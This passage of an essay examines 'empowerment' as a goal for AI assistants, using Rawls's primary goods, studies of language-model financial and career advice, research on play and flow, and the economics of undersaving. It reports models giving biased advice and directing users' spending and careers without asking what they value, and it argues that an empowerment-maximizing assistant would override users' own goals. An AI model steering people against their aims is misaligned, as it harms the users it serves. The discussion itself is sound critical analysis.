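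| With the advice | Can start it in six years | Four years of evenings with her daughter | Enters in six years |

The assistant has treated all three equally and counts the same success for each, but only the entrepreneur is better off.

Adding the parent's evenings to the model would hardly change the advice, because they would be a twenty-fifth outcome with no more weight than any one of the seven things she could buy.

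Defenders could answer that a more capable assistant would not need to take up anyone's evenings. Cannell expects a powerful AI to produce wealth for people directly, in which case the parent would lose no time with her daughter, and the man could leave the money behind when he entered the monastery. This is a good answer to the problem of lost time, but the assistant would still have a reason to argue against his vows, since a vow of poverty rules out most of what the money had made possible.

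### Rawls and his critics

Philosophers had a similar dispute in the 1970s about how to choose the rules of a just society. John Rawls proposed a thought experiment, the original position, in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their place in it or their own aims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he thought they would guarantee everyone a minimum of "all-purpose means", including income and wealth, with which to pursue their interests. Rawls called such means primary goods, which also include rights, liberties and opportunities.

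People in the original position face much the same problem as the assistant, because they must provide for someone whose aims they do not know. Critics soon objected that their answer was not neutral, and the philosopher Adrian Piper summarizes several of these objections in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*. In *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods* (1973), Adina Schwartz argued that if everyone in the original position prefers more primary goods to fewer, they will produce a society built on a preference for more wealth. Someone who then discovered she was a socialist would find that society unacceptable.

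Thomas Nagel argued in the same year that the idea of primary goods favors individualistic life plans over ones that depend on relationships between people. People might therefore commit themselves to arrangements that go against their deepest convictions.

Empowerment has a bias like the one Nagel described, and an example shows how large it can be. Five neighbors each have one coin, which can buy either a bench or a tree. Each controls her own purchase, so each has 1 bit of empowerment. None of them could afford to build a hall or plant an orchard alone, so they consider pooling their coins and voting on which to do.

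Suppose each neighbor expects the other four to vote independently, each equally likely to vote either way. Her vote then decides the result only when the others split two to two, which happens 37.5% of the time. Her empowerment over the result is about 0.10 bits, a tenth of what she had before. An assistant working for any one of the neighbors would advise her to keep her coin, even if all five wanted the hall.

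Heitzig and Potham mention a possible remedy: measuring the power of groups to attain collective goals as well as the power of individuals. This measure would count the hall among the things the neighbors can attain together. Leaving the coins unspent could still score higher, because a group also has more options before it commits.

Piper points out that the objections to Rawls share the assumption that the people in the original position are the same continuing persons who will later live in the society, with memories, attachments and the capacity for regret. This is plainly true of an assistant's user, since the parent who gives up six years of evenings is the same person who may later regret it. A defender of Rawls might still reject the assumption for the original position, which is only a thought experiment.

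### What primary goods are for

Rawls returned to the charge of individualism in *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, where he called it a misunderstanding to think that his theory was arbitrarily biased toward individualism or could use only instrumental ideas of the good. Primary goods are one of five ideas of the good that he finds in the theory, so he never meant them to be a complete account of what makes a life go well.

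Rawls also limited the purpose of primary goods. He held that society is responsible for giving citizens their basic liberties and a fair share of other primary goods, while citizens are responsible for adapting their aims to the share they can expect. On this view, society does not judge whether the monk's life is better than the entrepreneur's, and wanting something intensely does not give anyone a claim on what other people have.

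Rawls held that the information people need to decide what to give one another depends on the purpose. Friends choose a birthday present from close knowledge of what someone would like, while doctors look at what a patient needs to get well. Primary goods suit the purpose of deciding what citizens may claim from their society.

This is a reasonable defense of Rawls, but it does little to defend the assistant, whose task is closer to choosing a present. A government dividing up other people's taxes has a good reason to ignore how much the monk longs for the monastery, but an assistant helping him plan his own life does not.

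Rawls also did not ask anyone to gather as many primary goods as possible, but critics have questioned why people would want more of them once they have enough. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* considers whether a plan of life might be like climbing a mountain, with primary goods like climbing boots, valuable only as tools. On this view, the plan either succeeds or fails, and a climber who already has good boots gains nothing from a second pair.

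A climber can tell when she has enough equipment because she knows which mountain she wants to climb. An assistant that does not know whether its user wants to climb, dive or ski has a reason to equip her for all three, and it would count all the equipment as a gain even if she never used most of it. The assistant would therefore accumulate more for her than she will use because it does not know her goal, even if she has no desire for wealth in itself.

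The economist Amartya Sen made a different objection, that primary goods measure people's means and not what people can do with them. Suppose two women have the same income, but one has to spend much of hers on a wheelchair and adapted transport. Measured by income they are equal, although one can do much less. Sen's capability approach instead compares what each of them can do.

Heitzig and Potham say this approach inspired their measure of power. Their assistant would detect the difference between the two women, because it measures which goals each could attain. But it would not help the parent with her evenings, because it gives her goal no more weight than any other. A designer could prioritize especially important capabilities, though Heitzig and Potham note that a list of them is difficult to compile.

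### What language models advise about money

Advice from today's language models can show whether ordinary assistants already lean toward accumulating means such as wealth, credentials and status. It cannot show what an empowerment-maximizing assistant would do, because nobody trained these models to maximize empowerment. A lean toward accumulation would matter because around half of adults in the United States and Britain report using language models for financial guidance, according to surveys cited in *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026).

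Choukhmane and colleagues had 1,000 American adults write prompts that described their finances and asked for advice on spending, saving and investing. They gave these prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and used a second language model to convert the answers into amounts. They then simulated people who followed the advice every year of their adult lives, with realistic wages, job losses and investment returns.

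Much of the advice was sensible. Almost all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, while more than 20% of the real respondents in every age group had less than that. GPT-5.2 also recommended saving rates about 10 percentage points lower when a prompt mentioned financial hardship.

But GPT-5.2 recommended more saving than the life-cycle model can easily justify. Choukhmane and colleagues estimated how patient someone in that model would have to be to save as much as GPT-5.2 advised. The best fit was a yearly discount factor of 1.034, which gives enjoyment thirty years from now about 2.7 times the weight of enjoyment today. The estimates for two other AI models were similar, at 1.054 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 1.032 for the more recent GPT-5.6 Terra.

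GPT-5.2 also tended to recommend drawing little from savings. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and following the advice cut their spending by a similar percentage, even if they had enough money to avoid this. In the life-cycle model, people in the same position draw on their savings and their spending barely falls. In retirement, more than 98% of the recommended withdrawals were 4% of savings or less, while almost nobody in the life-cycle model withdrew so little.

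This resembles accumulation bias but probably has a different cause. GPT-5.2 seems to have relied on familiar rules of thumb. Financial advisers commonly use the 4% limit, and 31% of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%. Choukhmane and colleagues also suggest that the model may set high targets because people tend to save less than they are told to.

A different prompt corrected part of the problem. When the researchers supplied full financial details, referred to life-cycle planning and asked for advice in the person's best interest, the estimated discount factor fell to 0.99 and spending became steadier. Rephrasing the request would not correct an assistant whose only objective was empowerment, because it would still give enjoyment no weight.

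All these results describe people who follow the advice exactly every year. Real users may ignore much of it, and the study did not measure what they did.

### What they advise about careers and relationships

The evidence on careers is less direct. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, used 5,728 dilemmas posted on Reddit, 1,760 of them about careers. Each dilemma had two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped these values into four broad categories. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash then had to choose an option without explaining their choice.

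All three models chose "Benevolence & Connection" least often when it competed with other values. They preferred "Exploration & Growth" to it overall, and clearly so in the career dilemmas (p < 0.001 for each model). An ordinary language model might therefore also give unwelcome advice to the parent who wants to spend her evenings with her daughter.

However, favoring "Exploration & Growth" is not the same as favoring wealth. The category covers autonomy, novelty and personal development, so it could include a year of travel as easily as a degree. All three models also favored it over "Security & Stability", although a secure job is often the better way to build savings. The finding is closer to Nagel's worry about relationships than to Schwartz's about riches.

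The method also limits this result. Each option stood for a single value, while real choices usually involve several. The scores compare values only with one another, so they do not show whether the models give relationships less weight than a human adviser would.

Language models can also fail to be neutral by treating people differently. In sample answers from *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025), men received suggestions for more senior and better-paid jobs than women did. Choukhmane and colleagues tested for a similar difference by adding labels such as "I am a man" to otherwise identical prompts. The label alone accounted for about a third of the gap between men and women in recommended holdings of diversified shares, and differences in what men and women wrote accounted for the rest.

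An assistant that knew nothing about its users would avoid this kind of bias, since it would give a man and a woman in the same circumstances the same advice. This is an advantage of leaving personal goals out. But the assistant would also give the same advice to the monk and the entrepreneur, even though their differences should affect the advice.

A model can favor particular careers for reasons unrelated to the user's goals. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models that give AI too much prominence may narrow what people study, which careers they pursue and where they invest. Inflated salary estimates for AI jobs could strengthen this effect. An assistant that used those estimates to calculate how many options each career would open might recommend AI jobs to people who would gain little from them.

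The defense of empowerment relies on people ignoring career advice that does not suit them. But *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes conversations in which an AI told users what they "should" and "must" do about matters including spending habits and career paths, without asking what they valued. Users repeatedly sought its approval and often adopted its judgments as their own standards. Someone who used an empowerment-maximizing assistant this way might come to judge her spending by how many options it left her.

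## Whether leisure and play count in the measure

Many things people enjoy cost almost no money and leave people's lives almost unchanged. Suppose a woman spends an evening playing piano pieces she would remember without practice. She could stop at any moment, and at bedtime she has the same money, skills and friends as before.

### An evening at the piano

The table compares this evening with three others. She starts with seven coins and can spend any number of them at once, so her empowerment is log₂(7 + 1), or 3 bits.

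| Evening | Coins at bedtime | Empowerment at bedtime (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Plays the piano | 7 | 3 |
| Stares at the wall | 7 | 3 |
| Works overtime for one coin | 8 | 3.17 |
| Pays one coin for a concert | 6 | 2.81 |

The assistant has no reason to object to playing the piano, though it would have reason to object to the concert. But an evening at the piano, and every later one, scores the same as an evening spent staring at the wall and lower than one spent working overtime.

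Even if she already had as many coins as she could use within the horizon, the piano would still score lower than a language course or anything else that gave her a new option.

A designer could try to help by including sounds in the state. A piano has 88 keys, so with one finger she can play any of 88 notes or stay silent, which gives her 89 options, or 6.48 bits. The assistant would then have a reason to get her to the piano, but no reason to have her play, since she has the same options while sitting with her hands in her lap.

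Effective empowerment does depend on whether she plays. But when she plays a sonata from memory, the piece determines each note, so her choice of key adds almost no information. A child hitting keys at random would score much higher. Nobody has measured either version at a real piano, but both results follow from the formulas.

### Games and unnecessary obstacles

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could most easily get the ball into the hole by carrying it there, but she accepts the rules that forbid this because without them she couldn't play golf.

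Rules like these are a loss if one only counts options. A chess player starts with 16 pieces and 32 empty squares. If she could move any piece to any empty square, she could reach 512 positions, or 9 bits. The rules allow 20 opening moves, or 4.32 bits. A chess program that refuses illegal moves therefore reduces her empowerment by 4.68 bits on her first move. At a wooden board she could still cheat, so strictly her empowerment would stay at 9 bits, but only because the measure counts moves that would ruin the game.

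Defenders could reply that rules also create results that nobody could reach without them. Suits argued that a cheat cannot really win, because winning a game requires following its rules. A designer could therefore record wins and losses in the state.

The assistant would then have a reason to find her weak opponents, though many players would rather face an equal. She can win or lose as she pleases against a beginner, which gives her 1 bit of empowerment over the result. She can still lose on purpose against an equal, but her best play wins only half the time, which gives her about 0.32 bits, leaving draws aside.

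One commenter who otherwise agreed with Cannell's essay made a similar point about video games. The commenter said that barely winning under absurdly hard conditions felt far better than picking up an item that makes the character invincible.

### Activities that are complete at every moment

Aristotle distinguished activities that are incomplete until they end from activities that are complete at every moment. Someone building a house has not yet built it, but someone looking at a view has already seen it. The philosopher Kieran Setiya calls the two kinds telic and atelic, from the Greek word for an end. Walking home is telic, because it is over when the walker reaches the front door. Going for a walk is atelic, because the walker can stop but has no endpoint to reach.

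Setiya uses the distinction to explain why successful people can find their lives empty. Someone who cares only about projects loses each one by completing it, but activities like walking or listening to music can't be completed and so don't run out.

The distinction also helps explain why the evening at the piano is hard to include in the measure. A designer can describe the state in which a finished novel exists, but playing the piano produces no such result. If the measure is goal-attainment power, the designer could add the goal of having played tonight, but the woman would attain it with her first chord, and the next two hours would add nothing to the measure. A goal of having played for two hours would give the assistant a reason to let her continue, but it would turn the evening into a task.

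The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi studied climbers, dancers, chess players and others who put great effort into activities that brought them little or no outside reward. He called such activities autotelic, meaning that people do them for their own sake, even if they are also useful. He used the word "flow" for the complete absorption that often comes with them.

John Maynard Keynes worried about people who lose the ability to enjoy things this way. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that rising wealth would largely free people from economic need and leave them with the problem of how to use their leisure. He thought the people least prepared for this were the "purposive" ones, who care more about the distant results of what they do than about its quality now. His example is a man who loves his cat's kittens rather than the cat, or really the kittens'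 kittens, and so on forever.

Keynes hoped people would give up this habit once they were rich enough not to need it. But an assistant that maximizes empowerment would treat its user's life in much the same way, valuing each year for the choices it leaves open later.

### Whether fun comes from empowerment

Cannell argues that curiosity, and even fun, derive from empowerment, which is a stronger claim than that more options help people have fun. He attributes the appeal of video games to the exaggerated sense of growing power they give players. If he is right, an assistant that pursued human empowerment would be pursuing the source of fun.

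Byrnes replied that this could mean either that people seek fun because they really want empowerment, or that evolution gave them a taste for fun because it tended to empower their ancestors. He rejected the first explanation because children and animals play long before they could know that playing will be useful to them. Cannell answered that he mostly meant the second. Empowerment is too complex for a brain to calculate, so in his view evolution supplied rough substitutes, including curiosity and fun.

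This brings the two of them closer on where fun came from, but it does little to support an assistant that maximizes empowerment. People probably like sweet food because sugar gave their ancestors energy. They still enjoy sweeteners that contain no energy, and an adviser who replaced their dessert with oil because it has more energy would misunderstand what they wanted. Byrnes similarly concludes that people now want fun as an end, whatever explains their taste for it, so an AI that maximized their empowerment would pursue different things for them than they want for themselves.

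Steiner drew a comparison with a suggestion by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that an AI seeking surprising ways to compress data would create beautiful music. Steiner agreed that music can be compressed, but said an AI whose only goal was compression would make something else. By the same reasoning, fun often empowers people but is rarely the most empowering thing they could do. Cannell expected that an AI that changed people to empower them would keep fun or improve on it. This could be true of fun that builds skill or friendship, but he gave no reason to expect it of fun that has no such benefit.

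### Play that explores

Two studies of people playing games give Cannell some support. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analyzed more than four million moves by 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with earth, fire, water and air, and try to create new elements by combining two at a time. The game has 720 elements to find and offers no other reward for playing.

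Brändle and colleagues defined an element's empowerment as the number of different elements a player can make with it. Combining life with clay makes a human, which leads to 83 other elements, while combining life with space makes an alien, which leads only to a UFO. Players do not know the game's rules in advance, so the researchers used neural networks to estimate how promising each combination would seem. They then compared every combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried instead.

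Empowerment predicted these choices with a regression weight of 0.38, compared with 0.22 for a preference for elements the player had rarely used. Players were also more likely to keep playing after making elements that led to many others, which suggests that new possibilities were part of the appeal.

In a follow-up experiment, 97 people played a similar game with recognizable elements, and another 98 played a version with the same rules but scrambled pictures and nonsense names. The weight on empowerment was 0.30 in the recognizable version and −0.05 in the scrambled one. So players seem to have used their knowledge of the world to guess which elements would be useful, which they could not do in the scrambled version.

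Players might have been looking only for combinations that worked, and Brändle and colleagues acknowledge that a model based on that goal also described the players' choices well. When the researchers compared successful choices only with other successful combinations, and failures only with other failures, empowerment still had an effect, but its weight was just 0.08.

Players of the game also never have to choose between keeping an option and enjoying it, which is the problem critics raise. Making a human from life and clay uses up neither, and every element stays in the player's collection for good. Players' behavior therefore cannot show which they would have preferred.

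Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, used a richer game called Crafter, in which players gather food, cut down trees, build tools and fight off monsters. They let 24 adults and 26 children aged eight and over play for up to 20 minutes without a goal or a visible score. They then calculated how varied each player's situations were, how much new information the player gathered, and how much empowerment the player experienced.

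Players who unlocked more of the game's achievements had more varied experiences and more empowerment, but the amount of new information they gained showed no such relationship. Variety rose quickly and then leveled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that novelty may be a better guide early in exploration and control a better guide later.

This is weaker evidence about motives than it may seem. The achievements mark meaningful changes that the player controls, so a player who unlocks many will tend to score well on a measure of control whatever she was trying to do. The researchers also added up empowerment over all the situations a player had met, so the total tends to rise with experience. They left out ordinary movement, so a child who spent ten minutes wandering to look at the scenery would have gained no empowerment from it. Some children stopped early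 even though they were making very rapid progress.

Exploring and gaining control can also require different behavior. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) explains that an artificial agent that seeks novelty can get stuck watching random noise, which always offers something new but nothing to master. An agent that seeks empowerment has a reason to avoid slippery ice, where it cannot control where it will end up, whereas children on a winter playground often head straight for it.

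### Play that repeats

A person who plays cards with her brother every Sunday, or rereads a favorite novel, discovers nothing that opens up new possibilities. Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman (2022) studied similarly repetitive games in *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow*, with the idea of empowerment as one of their starting points. They propose that people experience more flow when they can learn more from their success at each step about whether they will get what they want.

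In most of the experiments, players tried to press a key before a tile disappeared, and a hit changed their chance of winning a small prize. If every hit wins and every miss loses, a player who hits the tile half the time gets 1 bit of information about the prize from finding out whether she hit it. If she improves to 80%, she gets only 0.72 bits, because she already expected to win. Players reported more flow when they got more information this way, and the amount they could expect to win did not explain the difference.

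This quantity is related to empowerment but can move in the opposite direction, as another experiment by Melnikoff and colleagues shows. They had 397 people play 50 rounds each of Rock, Paper, Scissors and Odds vs. Evens against a computer that chose at random. In Odds vs. Evens, each side shows one or two, and the winner depends on whether the total is odd or even. The researchers calculated the quantity as 1.58 bits for Rock, Paper, Scissors and 1 bit for Odds vs. Evens. As they predicted, players found Rock, Paper, Scissors more absorbing and more enjoyable (both p < 0.001).

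A player could not change her chance of winning either game, so her empowerment over the result was 0 bits in both. She had no more options after the fiftieth round than before the first. Control over the result therefore cannot have caused the extra enjoyment, but the experiment does not prove that information did, because the two games differ in other ways.

Melnikoff and colleagues suggest that flow may exist because it draws people toward activities in which they can learn which actions bring which results. This fits Cannell's account of where fun comes from. But people enjoyed a game against an opponent that chose at random, even though they could not learn to beat it. Their enjoyment fits Byrnes's claim that people now want fun whether or not it empowers them.

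### When people think of leisure as unproductive

An assistant that always ranked working overtime above playing the piano might affect its user even on evenings when she ignored its ranking. Tonietto, Malkoc and colleagues (2021), in *Viewing leisure as wasteful undermines enjoyment*, tested whether people's beliefs about leisure change how much they enjoy it.

The researchers first asked 302 people what they had done for Halloween. Among those who had gone to parties, bars or haunted houses, people who more strongly believed that leisure is wasteful had enjoyed themselves less. The belief was not significantly related to enjoyment among those who had taken children trick-or-treating or handed out candy, activities the researchers classed as more of a means to an end. In a separate survey of 199 students, those who held this belief more strongly reported more depression, anxiety and stress.

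Surveys cannot show whether the belief reduces enjoyment or low enjoyment leads to the belief, so Tonietto and colleagues ran an experiment with 458 students. Each student read one of four made-up newspaper articles and then took a break to watch a funny cat video.

| What the article said | Average enjoyment of the video (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Leisure is wasteful | 55.1 |
| Leisure is unproductive | 53.9 |
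| Leisure is productive | 63.0 |
| Nothing about leisure (it discussed coffee makers) | 63.8 |

The differences were barely statistically significant, and the comparison between "wasteful" and coffee makers fell just short of significance (p = 0.053). But another experiment with 351 students found a similar drop, from 67.1 to 59.2, even though the article it used praised leisure for being wasteful. A smaller study found the same pattern with the video game Tetris.

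In the experiment with four articles, calling leisure productive did not make it more enjoyable. One possible repair is for the assistant to defend a user's evening at the piano by pointing out that rest makes people work better. The evening might then stay in her diary, but these results give no reason to think she would enjoy it more.

Putting the evening in her diary could make her enjoy it less. *The Calendar Mindset*, by Tonietto and Malkoc, found across 13 studies that scheduling a leisure activity, such as a film or a coffee break, made it feel more like work and less enjoyable. Tonietto and colleagues also cite 2016 research by Jordan Etkin, which found that tracking leisure can reduce enjoyment. An assistant that maximized empowerment would have to track what its user did to estimate what she could do next, though it could perhaps do so without showing her the numbers.

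More leisure is not always better, either. Marissa Sharif, Cassie Mogilner and Hal Hershfield reported in 2021 that Americans with very little free time had lower well-being, but that those with a great deal were sometimes worse off too, partly because they felt unproductive. An assistant that encouraged people to take up something useful might therefore help someone with empty days, but it would give the same advice to someone with only one free evening a week.

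No one has tested whether an assistant's rankings would change people's beliefs about leisure the way a newspaper article can. If the rankings did, the assistant's advice could start to look better than it was. For example, a woman who came to see her evenings at the piano as wasted would enjoy them less, so she would lose less by working overtime.

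## Whether people save too little or too much

An assistant that steered people toward overtime and away from concerts would harm anyone who already saved enough. But many people save less than they intend to, and a push toward saving could help them follow their plans. Economists understand this kind of undersaving fairly well but disagree about how common it is.

### Present bias

Present bias means giving extra weight to the immediate present, so that one saves less than one planned. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, describes it with a short formula. If the future is certain, a person in period *t* values her spending as

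*U*ₜ = *u*(*c*ₜ) + *β*[*δu*(*c*ₜ₊₁) + *δ*²*u*(*c*ₜ₊₂) + …]

Here *u*(*c*) is the enjoyment she gets from spending *c*, and *δ* is an ordinary discount factor. The present-bias factor *β*, which is between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of all future enjoyment.

The factor *β* makes her change her mind. When she compares next year with the year after, *β* reduces the weight she gives both equally, so she is willing to start saving next year. Once next year arrives, *β* reduces only the weight of the year after, and she would rather put off saving again.

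Suppose she has wealth of 1 to spend over three periods and earns no interest. Her enjoyment is the natural logarithm of what she spends, *δ* is 1 and *β* is 0.7. If she plans before the first period begins, *β* reduces the weight on enjoyment in all three periods equally, so she plans to spend a third of her wealth in each. But in the first period she maximizes ln *c*₁ + 0.7(ln *c*₂ + ln *c*₃), so she spends 1/(1 + 2 × 0.7), or 0.417. She plans to divide the rest evenly between the other two periods, but in the second she again spends more than she planned.

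| | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her plan | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| What she spends | 0.417 | 0.343 | 0.240 |

By the standard of her original plan, the bias leaves her as badly off as losing 2.5% of her wealth at the start would. This standard is debatable, because in the first period she does prefer to spend 0.417. Economists who say such people save too little are judging them by the earlier plan.

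### How much say the assistant should have

If a person can spend any amount at once, an assistant that maximizes her empowerment would have her spend nothing. Suppose she spends a weighted average of the amount she wants and the assistant's choice of zero, and does not ask for more to offset its influence. The table shows what two people would spend in the first period.

| Assistant's share of the say | With present bias of 0.7 | Without present bias |
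|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 0.333 |
| One fifth | 0.333 | 0.267 |
| Half | 0.208 | 0.167 |
| All | 0 | 0 |

An assistant with one fifth of the say exactly restores the biased person's plan, but one with a larger share makes her spend too little. The unbiased person needs no help, and giving the assistant one fifth of the say leaves her as badly off as losing 1.1% of her wealth would, even if she can divide what is left evenly afterwards.

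The right share also changes over time. With *n* periods left, the share that restores the plan is

(1 − *β*)(*n* − 1)/*n*

This is 20% in the first period, 15% in the second and zero in the last, when she should spend whatever remains. If the assistant kept a 20% say throughout, she would die with 0.071 unspent. That would harm her as much as losing 7.3% of her wealth, nearly three times the harm from the bias it was meant to correct. Almost all the harm comes from the last period. If the assistant had no say in that period, the harm would fall to the equivalent of losing about 0.1% of her wealth.

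Laibson studies another remedy, in which people lock away part of their own money. He compares pensions and houses to the goose that laid golden eggs, because they bring large benefits over time but their owners lose money if they try to cash them in immediately. In his model, a person must give one period's notice before spending money from such an asset.

This notice period is enough to restore the plan in the example. Before the first period, she locks away 0.667, which leaves her 0.333 to spend. During the first period, she gives notice for half of the locked money. She is willing to divide it evenly because both remaining periods are in the future. In the second period, she would like to spend 0.392 but can get only 0.333. The lock would not make an unbiased person worse off unless she had an emergency.

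Some people already limit themselves in this way. Laibson quotes the economist Robert Strotz, who chose to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest on the earlier payments. At the end of 1994, American households held $28.5 trillion in domestic assets, and more than two thirds of that was hard to turn into cash quickly. This is weak evidence that people want to commit themselves, since they also buy houses to live in.

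An empowerment-maximizing assistant might advise against such a lock. If she has nine coins and locks away six, she can spend at most three in the next period, so she can reach 4 balances (2 bits) instead of 10 (3.32 bits). An assistant that looked only one period ahead would count this as a loss, even though she needs the lock. One that looked further ahead would not object, as with the pension locked for 20 years.

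### Automatic saving

Employers in the United States often offer a 401(k), a retirement account into which workers pay part of their wages. Under automatic enrollment, new workers contribute unless they opt out. Madrian and Shea published an early study of this policy in 2001. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) write in *Smaller than We Thought?* that this study and later ones found that automatic enrollment greatly increases the share of workers who contribute but raises average contributions only modestly.

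Thaler and Benartzi (2004) studied a scheme in which workers agree in advance to save part of their future raises. It suits people with present bias, because giving up money they do not yet have is easier than giving up money they could spend today. Workers who joined raised their contributions year after year. Many employers now use a version called auto-escalation, in which contributions rise each year unless the worker objects. Benartzi, Peleg and Thaler later found that about 25% of workers took part when they had to sign up, compared with about 85% when they had to opt out.

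These results suggested that a gentle push could greatly increase saving. Choi and colleagues tested this over a longer period at nine firms that introduced automatic policies between 2005 and 2011. They compared 62,430 workers hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Then they calculated how much each policy would raise saving if workers kept the same habits at every later job.

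Extrapolating in the way early studies suggested gave an average increase of 2.6% of income across the nine firms, while the full calculation gave 0.6%. Automatic enrollment alone added 0.6% of income, and auto-escalation added another 0.2%.

Part of the difference arises because workers who aren't automatically enrolled often start saving later on their own, so automatic enrollment partly brings forward saving they would have done anyway. A chart in the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows that among workers hired before automatic enrollment began, about 25% were contributing after one month and about 80% by the twentieth month.

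Many workers also refuse the yearly increases. In a larger group of 21 firms, Choi and colleagues found that only 43% accepted the first increase and 29% the third. When workers changed jobs, they often lost employer contributions they had not yet earned the right to keep, and they withdrew 42% of their balances as cash.

The nine firms may not be typical. In plans run by the investment company Vanguard, about 60% of workers accept the increases. When Choi and colleagues assumed acceptance rates that high, the estimated effect of auto-escalation rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of income, still well below what the early studies implied.

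Workers may also borrow to fund some of the extra saving. Beshears and colleagues (2024) estimated that new unsecured debt offsets about 20% of the pension saving created by automatic enrollment. They also found that enrolled workers were less likely to fall into financial distress, so the debt does not seem to have left them worse off overall.

Present bias may explain both the early success of these policies and the later losses. A person who keeps putting off leaving a savings plan may also spend the money as soon as changing jobs gives her access to it. An assistant that stayed with her from one job to the next could prevent this, but it would need to know whether she was taking the money out to buy a new car or because she had lost her income.

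### How many people undersave

Estimates of whether people need such help differ widely. Scholz, Seshadri and Khitatrakun (2006), in *Are Americans Saving “Optimally” for Retirement?*, calculated how much wealth each of 6,322 American households should have had in 1992, when the average head of household was 55.7 years old. They used a life-cycle model that allowed for medical bills, taxes and an uncertain length of life, and they had 41 years of earnings records for most households.

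Only 15.6% of households had less wealth than their target in the model, and the median shortfall among them was $5,260. The model also accounted for 86% of the variation in wealth between households, which would be surprising if most people saved carelessly. But when Scholz and colleagues excluded half of each family's housing wealth, the share that met its target fell from 84.4% to 61.2%.

Gomes, Hoyem and colleagues (2020), in *Retirement Savings Adequacy in U.S. Defined Contribution Plans*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used records of how more than 350,000 workers with 401(k) accounts actually saved from 2005 to 2010 to project each worker's future saving. About three quarters were not saving enough to keep up their standard of living after 65. The records came from Edelman Financial Engines, an investment adviser that employed one of the researchers.

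The Center for Retirement Research's *National Retirement Risk Index* estimates the share of working households likely to have too little money in retirement. That share fell from 47% in 2019 to 39% in 2022, mainly because house prices rose. The center warns that prices may not stay so high and that most retired people do not draw on the value of their homes.

| Estimate | People studied | Standard | Share falling short |
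|---|---|---|---|
| Scholz and colleagues | Older households in 1992 | Best plan in a life-cycle model | 15.6% |
| Gomes and colleagues | 401(k) savers, 2005–2010 | 80% of current spending | About 75% |
| Center for Retirement Research | Working households in 2022 | Replacing enough of earlier income | 39% |

The gap exists partly because the studies covered different people. Many of the older households had company pensions that paid a guaranteed income, while younger workers rely more on their own savings. But estimates for similar dates also differ. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Will the real retirement crisis please stand up?* describes a 2008 study by Scholz and Seshadri that found only 4% of households below their optimal wealth, while the risk index at the time was 44%.

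Much of the remaining disagreement is about which standard to use. Suppose a family of four spends $60,000 a year, including $20,000 on the children. Once the children leave, the parents can live as they did before on $40,000. A target of 80% of the family's current spending would be $48,000. Parents who saved enough to spend $44,000 a year would have saved too little to meet that target, but more than they need to maintain their standard of living.

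Scholz and colleagues ask whether a household has enough today, assuming it will follow the best saving plan from now on, while Gomes and colleagues assume that workers will keep behaving as they have. A worker with strong present bias could therefore have enough at 50 according to Scholz and colleagues' life-cycle model and still reach 65 with too little.

None of these estimates measures present bias directly, since a household can also fall short because its wages were low or someone was ill. Laibson gave more direct support in another paper, which showed that a model with present bias matches survey data on how far people say they undersave. The simulated people in that model would give up nine tenths of a year's income to have the government introduce the best possible savings incentives. Commitment could be worth that much to people with this bias, if the model describes them accurately.

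Even for people who undersave, saving more may solve only part of the problem. Gomes and colleagues calculated that two thirds of workers would still fall short if everyone contributed an extra 5% of pay, several times the increase that automatic policies achieved at the nine firms. The Center for Retirement Research's *How Would More Saving Affect the National Retirement Risk Index?* also found that an extra 5% reduced risk only modestly. Combining more saving with two more years of work cut the share at risk from 50% to about 25%. An assistant that considered only spending would miss the more effective advice for many people, which is to work longer, though one that maximized empowerment might well suggest it.

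Households' finances differ widely. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) reports on a large national survey. According to CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S*, the survey found that about 20% of households were behind on their debts in 2025, 7 percentage points more than in 2022. Median net worth was $504,000 for households headed by someone 75 or older and $33,000 for those headed by someone under 35. These figures do not show who saved the right amount, because young people normally have less wealth and inflation may have caused some of the missed payments.

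### The opposite mistake

Scholz and colleagues were more struck by how much households had saved beyond their targets than by how few had fallen short. Among the top tenth of households by lifetime earnings, the median target was $238,073 and median net worth was $393,000.

Saving more than a model recommends is not necessarily a mistake. The model left out any wish to leave money to others, and households that expected to do so had larger surpluses. Some households may also have earned higher investment returns than the model assumed. Scholz and colleagues found no sign that people had saved more because they expected to live longer.

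Putting off or refusing enjoyment is a mistake if people regret it later, a tendency that consumer researchers call hyperopia. Researchers cannot identify it from wealth records, because a couple with an extra $150,000 may be pleased to leave it to their children or may wish they had traveled while they were healthy.

The three-period example can describe hyperopia if *β* is above 1, although Laibson used only values below 1. With *β* = 1.3, a person spends 0.278 in the first period instead of the 0.333 she had planned. An assistant that favors spending nothing and has a one-fifth weight in the decision would reduce this to 0.222. The formula for the right share gives −20%, so a helpful assistant would have to push her toward spending.

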